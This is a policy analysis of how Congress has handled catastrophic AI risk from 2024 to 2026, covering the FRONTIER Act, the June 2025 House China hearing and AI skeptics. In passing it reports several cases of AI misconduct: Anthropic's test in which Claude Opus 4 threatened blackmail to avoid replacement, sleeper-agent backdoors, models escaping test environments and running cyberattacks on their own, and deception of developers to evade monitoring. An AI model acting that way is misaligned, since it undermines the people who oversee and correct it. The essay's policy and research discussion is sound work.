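Insiders are most useful when they describe things outsiders can't see. Saunders's claim about GPT-4 is valuable because he worked at OpenAI and named a specific weakness that an auditor could verify. Toner was bound by confidentiality obligations, so she took her examples from incidents the press had already reported. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI about two years earlier, and for an insider's account he quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who wrote that he barely looked at raw code anymore.

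Giving up a well-paid job suggests that a witness is sincere, but the witness could still be wrong. People who resign over safety are also probably more worried than those who stay, so their testimony is a poor guide to what a typical employee thinks. Toner and Saunders partly addressed this by saying that many colleagues shared their concerns, but an anonymous survey would be better evidence. Executives have the opposite bias. As Hawley noted in 2024, those who made optimistic predictions to his subcommittee always seemed to have a large financial interest in them.

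Their forecasts deserve less weight than their firsthand reports. The shortest timeline that Toner relayed, one year, passed in September 2025 without AI that could match people at most work. Saunders was more accurate in warning that AI systems might carry out cyberattacks on their own. This happened within two years, although the damage was far from catastrophic. His 10 percent estimate is harder to judge because even if nothing terrible happens by 2027, that is the outcome he considered more likely.

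Kokotajlo's 50 percent estimate is no easier to test, since he thinks failure by the end of 2028 is as likely as success. Senators can instead ask how low the odds would have to be before his proposals were no longer justified. Requiring companies to disclose incidents is a small enough burden to be justified even if the chance is 5 percent. Cutting research computing by 80 percent would delay useful advances as well as dangerous ones, so it needs stronger evidence.

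Congress would depend less on people who quit if independent investigators could work inside AI companies during a model's development. Kokotajlo said that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was allowed to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had six days on the premises. Hobbhahn proposed giving qualified outside researchers the same access as employees throughout development. These researchers could still be wrong about the future, but they could tell senators what a company's own tests had found.

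## The House AI task force report of 2024 and the House bills that followed

The House began its own study of AI in February 2024, when Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries created a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. Jay Obernolte chaired it, with Ted Lieu as co-chair. The task force published its report on December 17, 2024. The report has 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024), and is 273 pages long, according to *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025). Nineteen months after the report was published, Obernolte introduced a bill that would let the Commerce Department shut down a dangerous AI model.

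### A report organized by industry

The task force recommended "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework", according to Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*. Under this approach, the agencies that already oversee an industry also oversee its use of AI. For example, the Food and Drug Administration would oversee software that reads X-rays, and bank regulators would oversee software that approves loans.

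Regulating AI industry by industry can work well for AI that does a particular job badly, but it works less well for a general-purpose model that escapes from its developer's computers, because that danger isn't confined to one industry and no agency is clearly responsible for it. The task force's report has chapters on subjects such as health care, agriculture, small business and intellectual property, but none on AGI, loss of control or catastrophic risk.

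The chapter on national security came closest to addressing catastrophic risk. The task force asked for "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons and wanted the House Armed Services Committee to lead hearings on them, The Washington Times (2024) reported. But the main question about such weapons is how much freedom commanders should give a machine, whereas Bengio and Russell had warned senators about machines that people could not restrain even if they wanted to.

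The co-chairs thought it "unreasonable" to expect Congress to deal with AI all at once, and preferred small steps. Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* lists "Identify AI Issue Novelty" as one of their principles, which means working out whether AI has created a new problem or only a new version of an old one. This is sensible, since existing laws already cover much of the fraud and discrimination that people commit with AI. But loss of control is one of the few new AI problems, so the principle was a reason to give it more attention. Small steps also work best when Congress can correct its mistakes later, which might not be possible after a catastrophe.

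The makeup of the task force probably mattered too. DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) describes the report as "consensus-driven". The task force had equal numbers from each party, so members had good reason to leave out subjects that divided them. They must have known about catastrophic AI risk, because Bill Foster, who worries about deceptive AI, was a member, and Helen Toner and William Saunders had testified in the Senate three months earlier.

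Business groups liked the report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, said in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) that the findings closely matched its own call for a "sector-specific, risk-based approach". The task force discussed the benefits and drawbacks of preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state AI laws, but did not take a side. Obernolte and Lieu later took opposing positions on it.

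### The June 2026 draft

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft covered jobs, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would have required large frontier developers to publish plans for handling "catastrophic risk" and hire outside auditors, and barred them from retaliating against whistleblowers. But it would not have let any federal agency veto a model's release, as the International Association of Privacy Professionals noted in *A view from DC*.

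The draft would also have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to drop a similar measure. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

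Safety groups liked the rules but disliked the preemption of state laws that came with them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but said the protections were too weak to justify overriding the states, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Lieu, by then the fourth-ranking House Democrat, praised Obernolte and Trahan for their work but also objected to the preemption provision, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

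### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Two Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, joined them, but Lieu did not. Houchin said an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

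The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available;
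- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore covers both misuse and loss of control. It also covers much smaller disasters than people usually call "catastrophic", since an attack that seriously injured 51 people could count.

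#### Duties that grow with the company

A developer's duties would depend on its size. Any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold Hawley and Blumenthal used, would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the time it released the model. It would also have to tell the government about serious safety incidents.

A company would count as "large" if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. They would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they used only internally.

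The revenue requirement leaves a gap. A laboratory could raise several billion dollars, spend it all on trying to build superintelligence and sell nothing in the meantime. It would not count as large, so it would not need a safety plan or an audit. Congress could fix this by dropping the revenue test, but the Commerce Department could not, because the bill would let officials raise the thresholds but never lower them. Officials would also be unable to lower the computing threshold if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

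The strictest rules would apply to "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department and give it access to their unredacted records at any time. The organization would judge whether a company's safety plan was good enough, whereas an ordinary auditor would check whether the company had followed it.

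A verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering both how likely a disaster was and how bad it would be. The result could depend almost entirely on a guess about the likelihood. If the chance of extinction were one in 1,000, Don Beyer's figure, few products could be worth the risk. If it were one in a billion, the expected toll would be eight deaths, and almost any useful model would pass. Two competent verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

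Companies would also hire their own verifiers, who might be lenient to keep the work. The bill deals with this fairly well. Verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the industry, and Congress's auditors would report on this every year. A verifier would lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That would give verifiers a reason to be strict, although someone else would have to discover the mistake first.

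#### Reports of escape and deception

Developers would have to report four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, notes that only the second requires any harm. It adds that the reporting deadline fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours.

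The bill does not define loss of control, so a company that did not want to report an escape could argue that it had never lost control. Hawley and Blumenthal defined the term very broadly, which creates the opposite problem.

The rule on deception is more precise. It covers only deception that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. Without the exception for tests, developers would have to report every successful experiment and might run fewer of them. But much of the public evidence that AI models deceive people comes from such experiments, and the government would have to rely on companies' published reports for the results, which the companies could redact.

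#### Orders to stop a model

The June draft left decisions about release to companies, but the July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only after finding again that the danger existed. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

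Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, or $3.65 billion a year, enough to worry almost any company. Willful violators could also face criminal charges. Officials could also stop internal use, which neither the Hawley–Blumenthal bill nor the Romney bill would allow.

It is less clear how often the Secretary could use this power. The July attack on Hugging Face fits part of the definition of a catastrophic risk because it was a cyberattack that no person directed. But it injured no one, and to issue an order the Secretary would have to argue that the same model might soon hurt more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. A company with good lawyers could dispute that claim for weeks, although the provisional order might remain in force during the dispute.

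The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office adds that no federal official other than the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This protects companies from conflicting orders. It also means that if the Secretary did not take a danger seriously, no other part of the government could step in on those grounds.

#### Overriding the states

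The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says the bill targets laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still pass laws that protect children, regulate how businesses use AI or control what AI their own agencies buy.

This is narrower than the June draft and won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that objected to the draft, now supports the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Peters argued that companies needed uniform rules "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". His argument is stronger for frontier models than for most products, because a developer generally trains one model and sells it everywhere.

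Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) remained opposed. It pointed out that the override would start immediately, but the new industry of licensed verifiers would take years to set up. Even safety plans and audits would not be due until a year after the bill became law. States could therefore lose their rules well before the federal ones took effect, and having neither could be dangerous when the risks are catastrophic. The override also has no end date, whereas the June draft's would have expired after three years.

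ARI also complained that developers would still decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat. This is mostly right, since a company would not need permission and the Secretary could step in only when the danger was imminent. The bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protection, so an employee who thought a company was hiding such a danger would have to rely on Grassley's separate bill.

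The sponsors could have fixed the timing problem by keeping state laws in force until the federal rules began.

### How far Obernolte has moved

Obernolte still talks about AI much as the task force did. He said the FRONTIER Act would let regulation keep up with AI "without undermining American innovation", give developers "clear rules of the road" and focus on the largest companies. But the bill departs from the 2024 report in that it would regulate a model based on what it might do, whatever industry used it, and would create a new official in the Commerce Department to oversee the rules.

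The bill is a compromise with a Democrat, so it's hard to know which parts Obernolte wanted. He may have accepted emergency orders to get a national standard. The letter he signed on September 16, 2026, is better evidence of his own views. In it, ten House members, three of them Republicans, urged House leaders to respond to the Hugging Face attack and similar "warning shots before true catastrophes occur", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Obernolte and Lieu had thought in 2024 that it was unreasonable to expect quick action, but both signed this letter asking for it.

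The letter mentions threats to critical infrastructure and the financial system. These are catastrophic risks, but someone can worry about them without believing that AI might cause extinction. The summer's events seem to have persuaded Obernolte that AI agents can do serious damage without being told to. That is a smaller change of view than the one Bengio described to senators in 2023.

House leaders did not act on the FRONTIER Act that summer. Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and wanted a markup in September and new language on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill had gone to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day Obernolte introduced it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in Energy and Commerce in early September.

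### The November proposals

After the election, Trahan proposed revisions that would make the bill's federal standard a minimum, leaving stronger state laws in force. They would also let the government order companies to correct problems. Under the July bill, officials could fine a company or, in an emergency, suspend its model, but a corrective order could address a danger before it became an emergency. The revisions kept the ideas of independent evaluators and reports of models that deceive their developers.

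A federal minimum answers the strongest objection from Lieu and ARI, because states could still do better if the federal agency were weak or slow. But it removes the uniform standard that Obernolte, Peters and much of the industry wanted. Supporters of the July bill might reasonably ask what companies would get in exchange for audits and emergency orders.

On November 19, 2026, Beyer, California Democrat Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It too would require safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers, with fines for violations. It would also let the government stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger". Jacobs complained that companies wrote their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments", according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan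 AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Maloy wanted developers to "show they've done their homework" before wide release, and liked that the plan left room for "Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards. Her support shows that a Republican can favor both federal safety rules and state authority over AI. Many Republicans who dislike federal regulation have also traditionally defended state power, so a federal minimum might lose fewer Republican votes than the industry's preference for uniform rules suggests.

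| | Task force report, 2024 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Mainly misuse and harms in particular industries | Help with weapons, attacks and crimes by unsupervised AI, and evading control | Threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security |
| Duties on developers | No binding duties | Risk reports, safety plans, audits and incident reports, plus verification for the largest | Safety plans, incident reports, transparency and outside checks |
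| Federal power to stop a model | None proposed | Temporary orders against an imminent catastrophic risk | Emergency authority against a serious and immediate danger |
| State law | Discusses preemption without taking a side | Overrides state rules on the same subjects | Lets states set stronger rules |

The two 2026 proposals would place most of the same duties on developers, and both would give the government a power that the task force did not recommend. They differ mainly in how they treat states. Beyer said he and his partners were still seeking advice on the text of the SAFE AI Act, so details such as which companies it covers could change.

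### The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On the day the outline came out, Beyer, Nathaniel Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, started a caucus on AI, an informal group of members who share an interest. Their announcement, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026), lists "catastrophic misuse" and "loss of control over advanced systems" among the dangers. It cites the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face and three incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' systems.

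The caucus plans to endorse bills and develop its own proposals. After a serious incident, it would quickly bring in developers, independent experts and officials to brief members. This could help members who aren't on the committees that handle AI and might otherwise learn about an incident from the news. But a caucus can't hold a markup, send a bill to the floor or force a company to hand over information.

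The AI safety caucus began with 21 Democrats and eight Republicans, counting its three co-chairs, or about one in 15 House members. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considered the Republican support notable because the White House opposed regulating AI. Three of the Republicans were from Utah.

Joining the caucus doesn't commit a member to any particular law. Whitesides said that people too often presented the choice as "doing nothing" or "banning AI altogether", and that he wanted something in between. But the founding members include Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, along with Obernolte and Brad Sherman. Trahan, Jacobs and Maloy are also founding members, so the caucus will probably have to settle the dispute over state laws internally before it can endorse a single frontier AI bill.

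## Losing control of AI or losing to China: the June 2025 House hearing

On June 25, 2025, the House Select Committee on China held a hearing about staying ahead of China in AI, and several members used it to ask what would happen if nobody could control the technology. The committee wanted to examine how America could "outpace authoritarian regimes" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge*, 2025). John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the committee, opened the hearing by saying that the country was in "a new Cold War". The fear of losing control of AI and the fear of losing to China can lead Congress toward opposite policies, because a law that slows American companies might make the first outcome less likely but the second more likely.

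### Beall's two races

Mark Beall helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now runs government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. The first was for commercial dominance, including military and geopolitical advantage, and he thought America could win it. The second was toward superintelligence. He called it "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system, and he thought any nation that built one could cause a crisis.

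Beall proposed different policies for each race. To win the commercial race, he wanted less regulation, faster military adoption of AI, and a crackdown on chip smuggling. He cited an estimate that smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth around $2 billion, into China in a single year. For superintelligence, he wanted a classified government program to measure the risks of weapons and of losing control. If uncontrollable AI seemed imminent, he thought the United States should consider narrow talks with China about safeguards each side could verify.

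The distinction is useful because a country could win the commercial race and still lose control of the AI it built. But both races use the same chips, data centers and researchers. A company that trains a more capable model to beat its Chinese rivals may also bring superintelligence closer, so the "acceleration" Beall recommended for one race could make the other more dangerous. His testing program could at least show Congress when that was happening.

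### Clark's evidence from Anthropic

In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) also argued that winning was "a necessary but not sufficient achievement" because "we have to get safety right". He expected that companies could build AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by late 2026 or early 2027.

Clark described a test in which Anthropic had its Claude Opus 4 model act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. In some versions of the test, the model threatened to reveal the affair to try to preserve itself. Clark said models from every major AI company behaved similarly in tests. He stressed that the setup was extreme and that Anthropic had not yet seen such behavior in the real world.

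Clark concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". The test supports only part of this. Anthropic, an American company, looked for the problem and published what it found, which is much better than not looking, but the test does not show that the company knew how to prevent the behavior.

He also compared Anthropic's models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 models he put about six months behind the American frontier. When Anthropic asked the newest R1 model 24 worrying questions about biological weapons, it refused to answer four, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. But on tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the same R1 model scored about 22 out of 100, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than 80. R1 beat the newest Claude models on the hardest questions in one evaluation, though.

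These results give some support to both fears. The Chinese model had weaker safeguards, but the American one was generally better at the dangerous science. The leading country will usually face new dangers first, and by Clark's estimate the United States had about six months to deal with them before China faced them too.

### What members asked

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip that he said was from *The Matrix* and described it as humans fighting a rogue AI army "broken loose from human control". He called the army a form of AGI, then said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, which would "inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". Within a few sentences, he had shifted from the danger of AI escaping human control to the danger of China controlling it. Export limits might help with the second danger, but they would do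 nothing about an American system that escaped.

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems, and whether this could have global consequences "regardless of whether we get our own houses into order". She also asked whether any country's loss of control, including America's, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. She had spent most of her time on agency budgets and infrastructure, so she had to ask the witnesses for written answers.

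Her questions complicate both sides of the argument. If an escaped Chinese system could harm Americans, neither restraining American companies alone nor beating China would make the country safe, and Americans would benefit if Chinese developers had good safeguards.

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many committee members. He concluded that America had to win, and he worried that safety and speed were "conflicting values". Clark disagreed, saying that airbags and seat belts had helped carmakers sell more cars and that AI companies had so far seen no tradeoff.

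The comparison works for safety features that protect the customer, but less well for preventing a catastrophe that mostly kills other people, since a buyer has little reason to pay more for that. Clark seemed less sure later in the hearing. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk AI should have to pass outside checks, and Clark said the question illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible". He thought it was too early to require such checks because experts first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. That would have left Congress very little time to act before the powerful AI he was predicting arrived.

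Nathaniel Moran first asked Clark what the country most needed to win the AI competition, and Clark said electric power. Moran then asked how the United States could benefit from AI that does its own research while keeping China from developing the same ability. Clark replied that "you wouldn't want an AI system that very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its successor. According to Clark's written testimony, the newest R1 could speed up the training of another AI model by 8.5 percent, compared with 200 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 400 percent for an experienced engineer. American developers were therefore much closer than Chinese developers to building AI that does its own research.

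When Moran asked what red line the Chinese must not cross, Beall said the danger would start once an AGI-level system could build its own successors. He did not limit this to Chinese systems. Moran "absolutely" agreed, then repeated that America had to win the race.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark if he should worry about the blackmail test. Clark told him not to, because AI companies did this research and published it. He added that a model could contain a "sleeper agent", which behaves normally until a particular word or phrase triggers it. He said that checking one model for this would take an Anthropic team about a month. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

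Several members kept to competition alone:

- Moolenaar asked about chip smuggling, export controls and how to attract foreign researchers safely.
- Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked about Chinese theft of American technology.
- Zach Nunn, also an Iowa Republican, asked whether the country was ready for an AI-accelerated cyberattack and how government and business could counter China.
- Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked whether state AI laws would hold the country back.
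- Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, talked about superintelligence, but only as a prize that America should pursue with the urgency of the Manhattan Project.

Of the 14 members who speak in the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), only four raised the danger of AI acting against people's wishes. They were Democrats Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda and Republicans Dunn and Moran. Among the others, André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, asked about propaganda, and Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, asked about jobs.

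Transformer reported that members showed a level of awareness "unthinkable just months ago". The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, was pleased with some of the questions but thought most of the 100 minutes went to ordinary economic and security matters. Witnesses had given the Senate at least as strong a warning in July 2023. The 2025 hearing was new in that members of both parties raised the subject even though the hearing was about something else.

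Members came away from the June 2025 hearing with different impressions. At a later hearing, Representative André Carson said the June session had made clear that the stakes of competition with China "could not be higher" (Office of Representative André Carson, *Representative André Carson's Opening Statement*).

### Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act

Krishnamoorthi said at the hearing that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to "be aligned with human values" and to comply with the laws that apply to humans. He said that no AI, whether American or Chinese, should reach the public "until we know it is safe", and called his idea common sense.

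Few people would object to the aim, but thezvi pointed out that nobody knows how to ensure that an AGI has human values or obeys the law. A strict version of the bill might therefore effectively ban AGI until researchers solved that problem. A loose version might only require a model to pass a few tests, which a deceptive model could also pass. The bill would also need to define AGI, choose whose values counted and decide who was responsible when an AI broke the law. If it applied only to release, it would not cover an AGI that escaped before then.

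Congress could stop a Chinese company from selling such a system in the United States, but not from building one. A commenter on *You get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress*, a LessWrong post that asked readers to support the plan, made a similar point about China taking the lead. The bill had no public text at that stage, and Krishnamoorthi had not introduced it.

On the day of the hearing, he and Moolenaar did introduce the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models. A ban on named countries' products is much easier to write than a test for human values, and the ban already had a Republican sponsor.

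### The case for racing China

The argument against slowing American companies is that whoever leads in AI will gain a decisive advantage, and China will not slow down. On this view, if Congress limits American developers, it will only shift the danger to a country with fewer safeguards.

Torres made the claim about advantage most plainly, saying that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. A lead is less decisive if others can catch up quickly. Being six months ahead in ordinary AI might bring profits and some military benefit, but probably not lasting dominance. If AI could do its own research, a short lead might grow very quickly. But Beall thought the danger of losing control would begin at the same point, so the leader would be least sure of being able to use its lead when that lead was most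 valuable.

Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, said he suspected that there was "no parallel conversation" about AI's risks in China, but he gave no evidence. Even if he was right that China would not slow down alone, it might slow down under an agreement that also bound the United States.

The claim that American limits would only shift the danger is fairly convincing if Congress imposes a long pause and no other country follows. It is a much weaker argument against a safety test that delays a release by a few weeks. Mahnken also called China a "fast follower" that improves on other countries' inventions. If he is right, faster American progress also speeds up China's. The committee returned to this problem in April 2026 with a hearing on Chinese efforts to acquire American AI. According to the House Select Committee Democrats'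 *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (2026), Khanna, by then the senior Democrat, asked about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

### Three replies

#### An uncontrolled system threatens its builder

Suppose the United States has a 60 percent chance of building superintelligence before China if it moves carefully, and whichever country builds it has a 10 percent chance of losing control. At full speed, America's chance rises to 80 percent, but less testing raises the chance of losing control to 20 percent.

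| Outcome | Careful pace | Full speed |
|---|---|---|
| The United States builds it and keeps control | 54% | 64% |
| China builds it and keeps control | 36% | 16% |
| Nobody controls it | 10% | 20% |

Going faster makes a Chinese victory 20 percentage points less likely, but it makes an American victory and a catastrophe each 10 points more likely. Full speed is therefore better only for someone who thinks a Chinese victory is closer in value to catastrophe than to an American victory. That view would be hard to defend if the catastrophe is human extinction.

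The numbers are made up, and smaller effects on safety would favor going faster. But they show why members who agree on every forecast could still disagree about what to do if they differ on how bad it would be for China to lead in AI.

#### Chip controls can buy time

Beall told LaHood that a race depends on "relative velocity", so the United States could keep its lead by slowing China down as well as by speeding itself up. If American developers were six months ahead and a testing law delayed them by two months, their lead would fall to four. If better chip controls then delayed Chinese developers by three months, it would rise to seven. Amodei had made much the same case to senators in 2023.

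Mahnken supported export controls but warned they would not be enough. He said that controls on nuclear technology had slowed its spread because only a small group of people held a well-defined set of materials and knowledge. Even so, he said, North Korea and Iran had reached or passed the nuclear threshold. AI chips are much harder to contain. Beall pointed out that, besides smuggling restricted chips, Chinese companies could rent them through cloud services or download openly published American models.

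Members have proposed several ways to tighten the controls. Moolenaar's Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have location verification. He also sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would make exporters certify that American buyers have priority over buyers in "countries of concern". A bill from Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, would bar most sales of the most advanced chips to those countries, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). These bills would make American AI safer only if developers spent some of the extra time on safety.

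#### A verified agreement may be possible

Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI. He worried mainly about what China would do, and thought America had to lead because it would be hard to "regulate from behind". Mahnken answered that the world was very far from such an agreement because nobody knew how AI would develop.

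Verification would be difficult too. Inspectors can count large data centers but can't easily tell what software they run. Better ways to locate chips might help verify an agreement as well as enforce export controls. Beall's plan to consider talks once uncontrollable AI seemed imminent could leave too little time to develop such methods. He told Moulton that governments are always either too early or too late on fast-changing issues, which seems a good reason to start early.

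### Members who hold both fears

Moran wants to beat China in AI and also supports limits at home. He thinks a hostile government should not lead in AI, so he wants to keep advanced American technology from China. He also thinks that AI that does its own research could become uncontrollable in any country, so he sponsored the bills on incident reports and shutdowns. Export controls could give American companies time to comply with those bills without falling behind.

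This position is consistent, but it depends on chip controls slowing China more than domestic rules slow American companies. Moran's own bills would probably meet that condition, because reporting an incident takes little time and most companies would never receive a shutdown order. A long pause might slow American companies more than the controls slow China.

Beall supported Moran and Lieu's shutdown bill in 2026, saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. Good brakes do let a driver take corners faster, but the analogy doesn't address the fear among members worried about China that only the United States would have to slow down.

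Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, combine export controls with far stricter domestic limits. Their bill would stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed laws on safety, jobs and other matters. It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable policies, so China would have to adopt similar rules to buy American chips. If China learned to make good enough chips itself, the ban could slow it less, while the construction freeze would still hold back American companies.

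### The argument in September 2026

Senators returned to the subject on September 30, 2026, at Hawley's hearing on rogue AI. By then the evidence included OpenAI's agents breaking into a real company and experiments like Anthropic's blackmail test. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not adopt similar limits, Liu reported. Joni Ernst favored better safeguards but not halting development, because she did not expect China to stop too.

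Ruben Gallego doubted what he called "this whole China hypothesis". He asked why a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue AI agents "go crazy" in its tightly controlled economy and society.

Gallego had a good point about rogue agents, which could threaten the Communist Party's control as much as anyone's safety. But a government can restrict how people use AI and still develop it as fast as possible. Clark's 2025 evidence fits this distinction, since DeepSeek had trained its models to follow party doctrine but had done little to stop them from helping with biological weapons. Ernst was probably right that China would not join a pause just because America began one. Her objection is weaker against liability rules like Hawley's, which would not require a pause.

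Hawley's call for new AI rules at the hearing put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, Roll Call reported. The disagreement about China did not closely follow party lines, since Peters shared Ernst's worry and Gallego did not. Peters would worry only if China refused similar limits, and the United States could find out whether it would by proposing some.

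## Members who reject warnings of AI catastrophe

Some members doubt the warnings themselves. Ted Cruz has argued this view most fully. Since January 2025 he has chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, which has more power over AI bills than any other Senate committee. It has received about 37 percent of the Senate's AI bills in the current Congress, compared with 16 percent for the next most active committee, according to the legal news site Lawfare.

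### Cruz's case against regulation

In September 2023, while Blumenthal and Hawley were promoting their licensing plan, Cruz complained of "Terminator-style fearmongering" about AI that would build weapons of mass destruction or become sentient and destroy humanity. In a hearing statement published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*, he described AI as "computer code developed by humans" and "not a murderous robot". Cruz accepted that AI carried some risks, but he said the ones his colleagues had raised were misinformation, discrimination and security, and he had "a hard time viewing them as existential risks". He thought Congress understood so little about AI that it would do more harm than good, and he wanted the government to enforce existing laws before writing new ones.

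Cruz's favorite precedent is the internet. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, a record of two interviews from September 2025, he says that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that America's is now more than 50 percent larger. He thinks Europe killed its technology industry by requiring companies to get approval in advance, while President Clinton and Congress left the internet mostly alone. But he also credits shale oil and gas for part of America's lead, and the two economies differ in many other ways. Companies could also fix most of the internet's early failures afterward, but they might not be able to do that if an AI escaped human control.

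By mid-2025 many members shared his priorities. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, described the 2023 debate as "far more fear-based" and found that the race with China had become Congress's main concern about AI (*AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025*, 2025).

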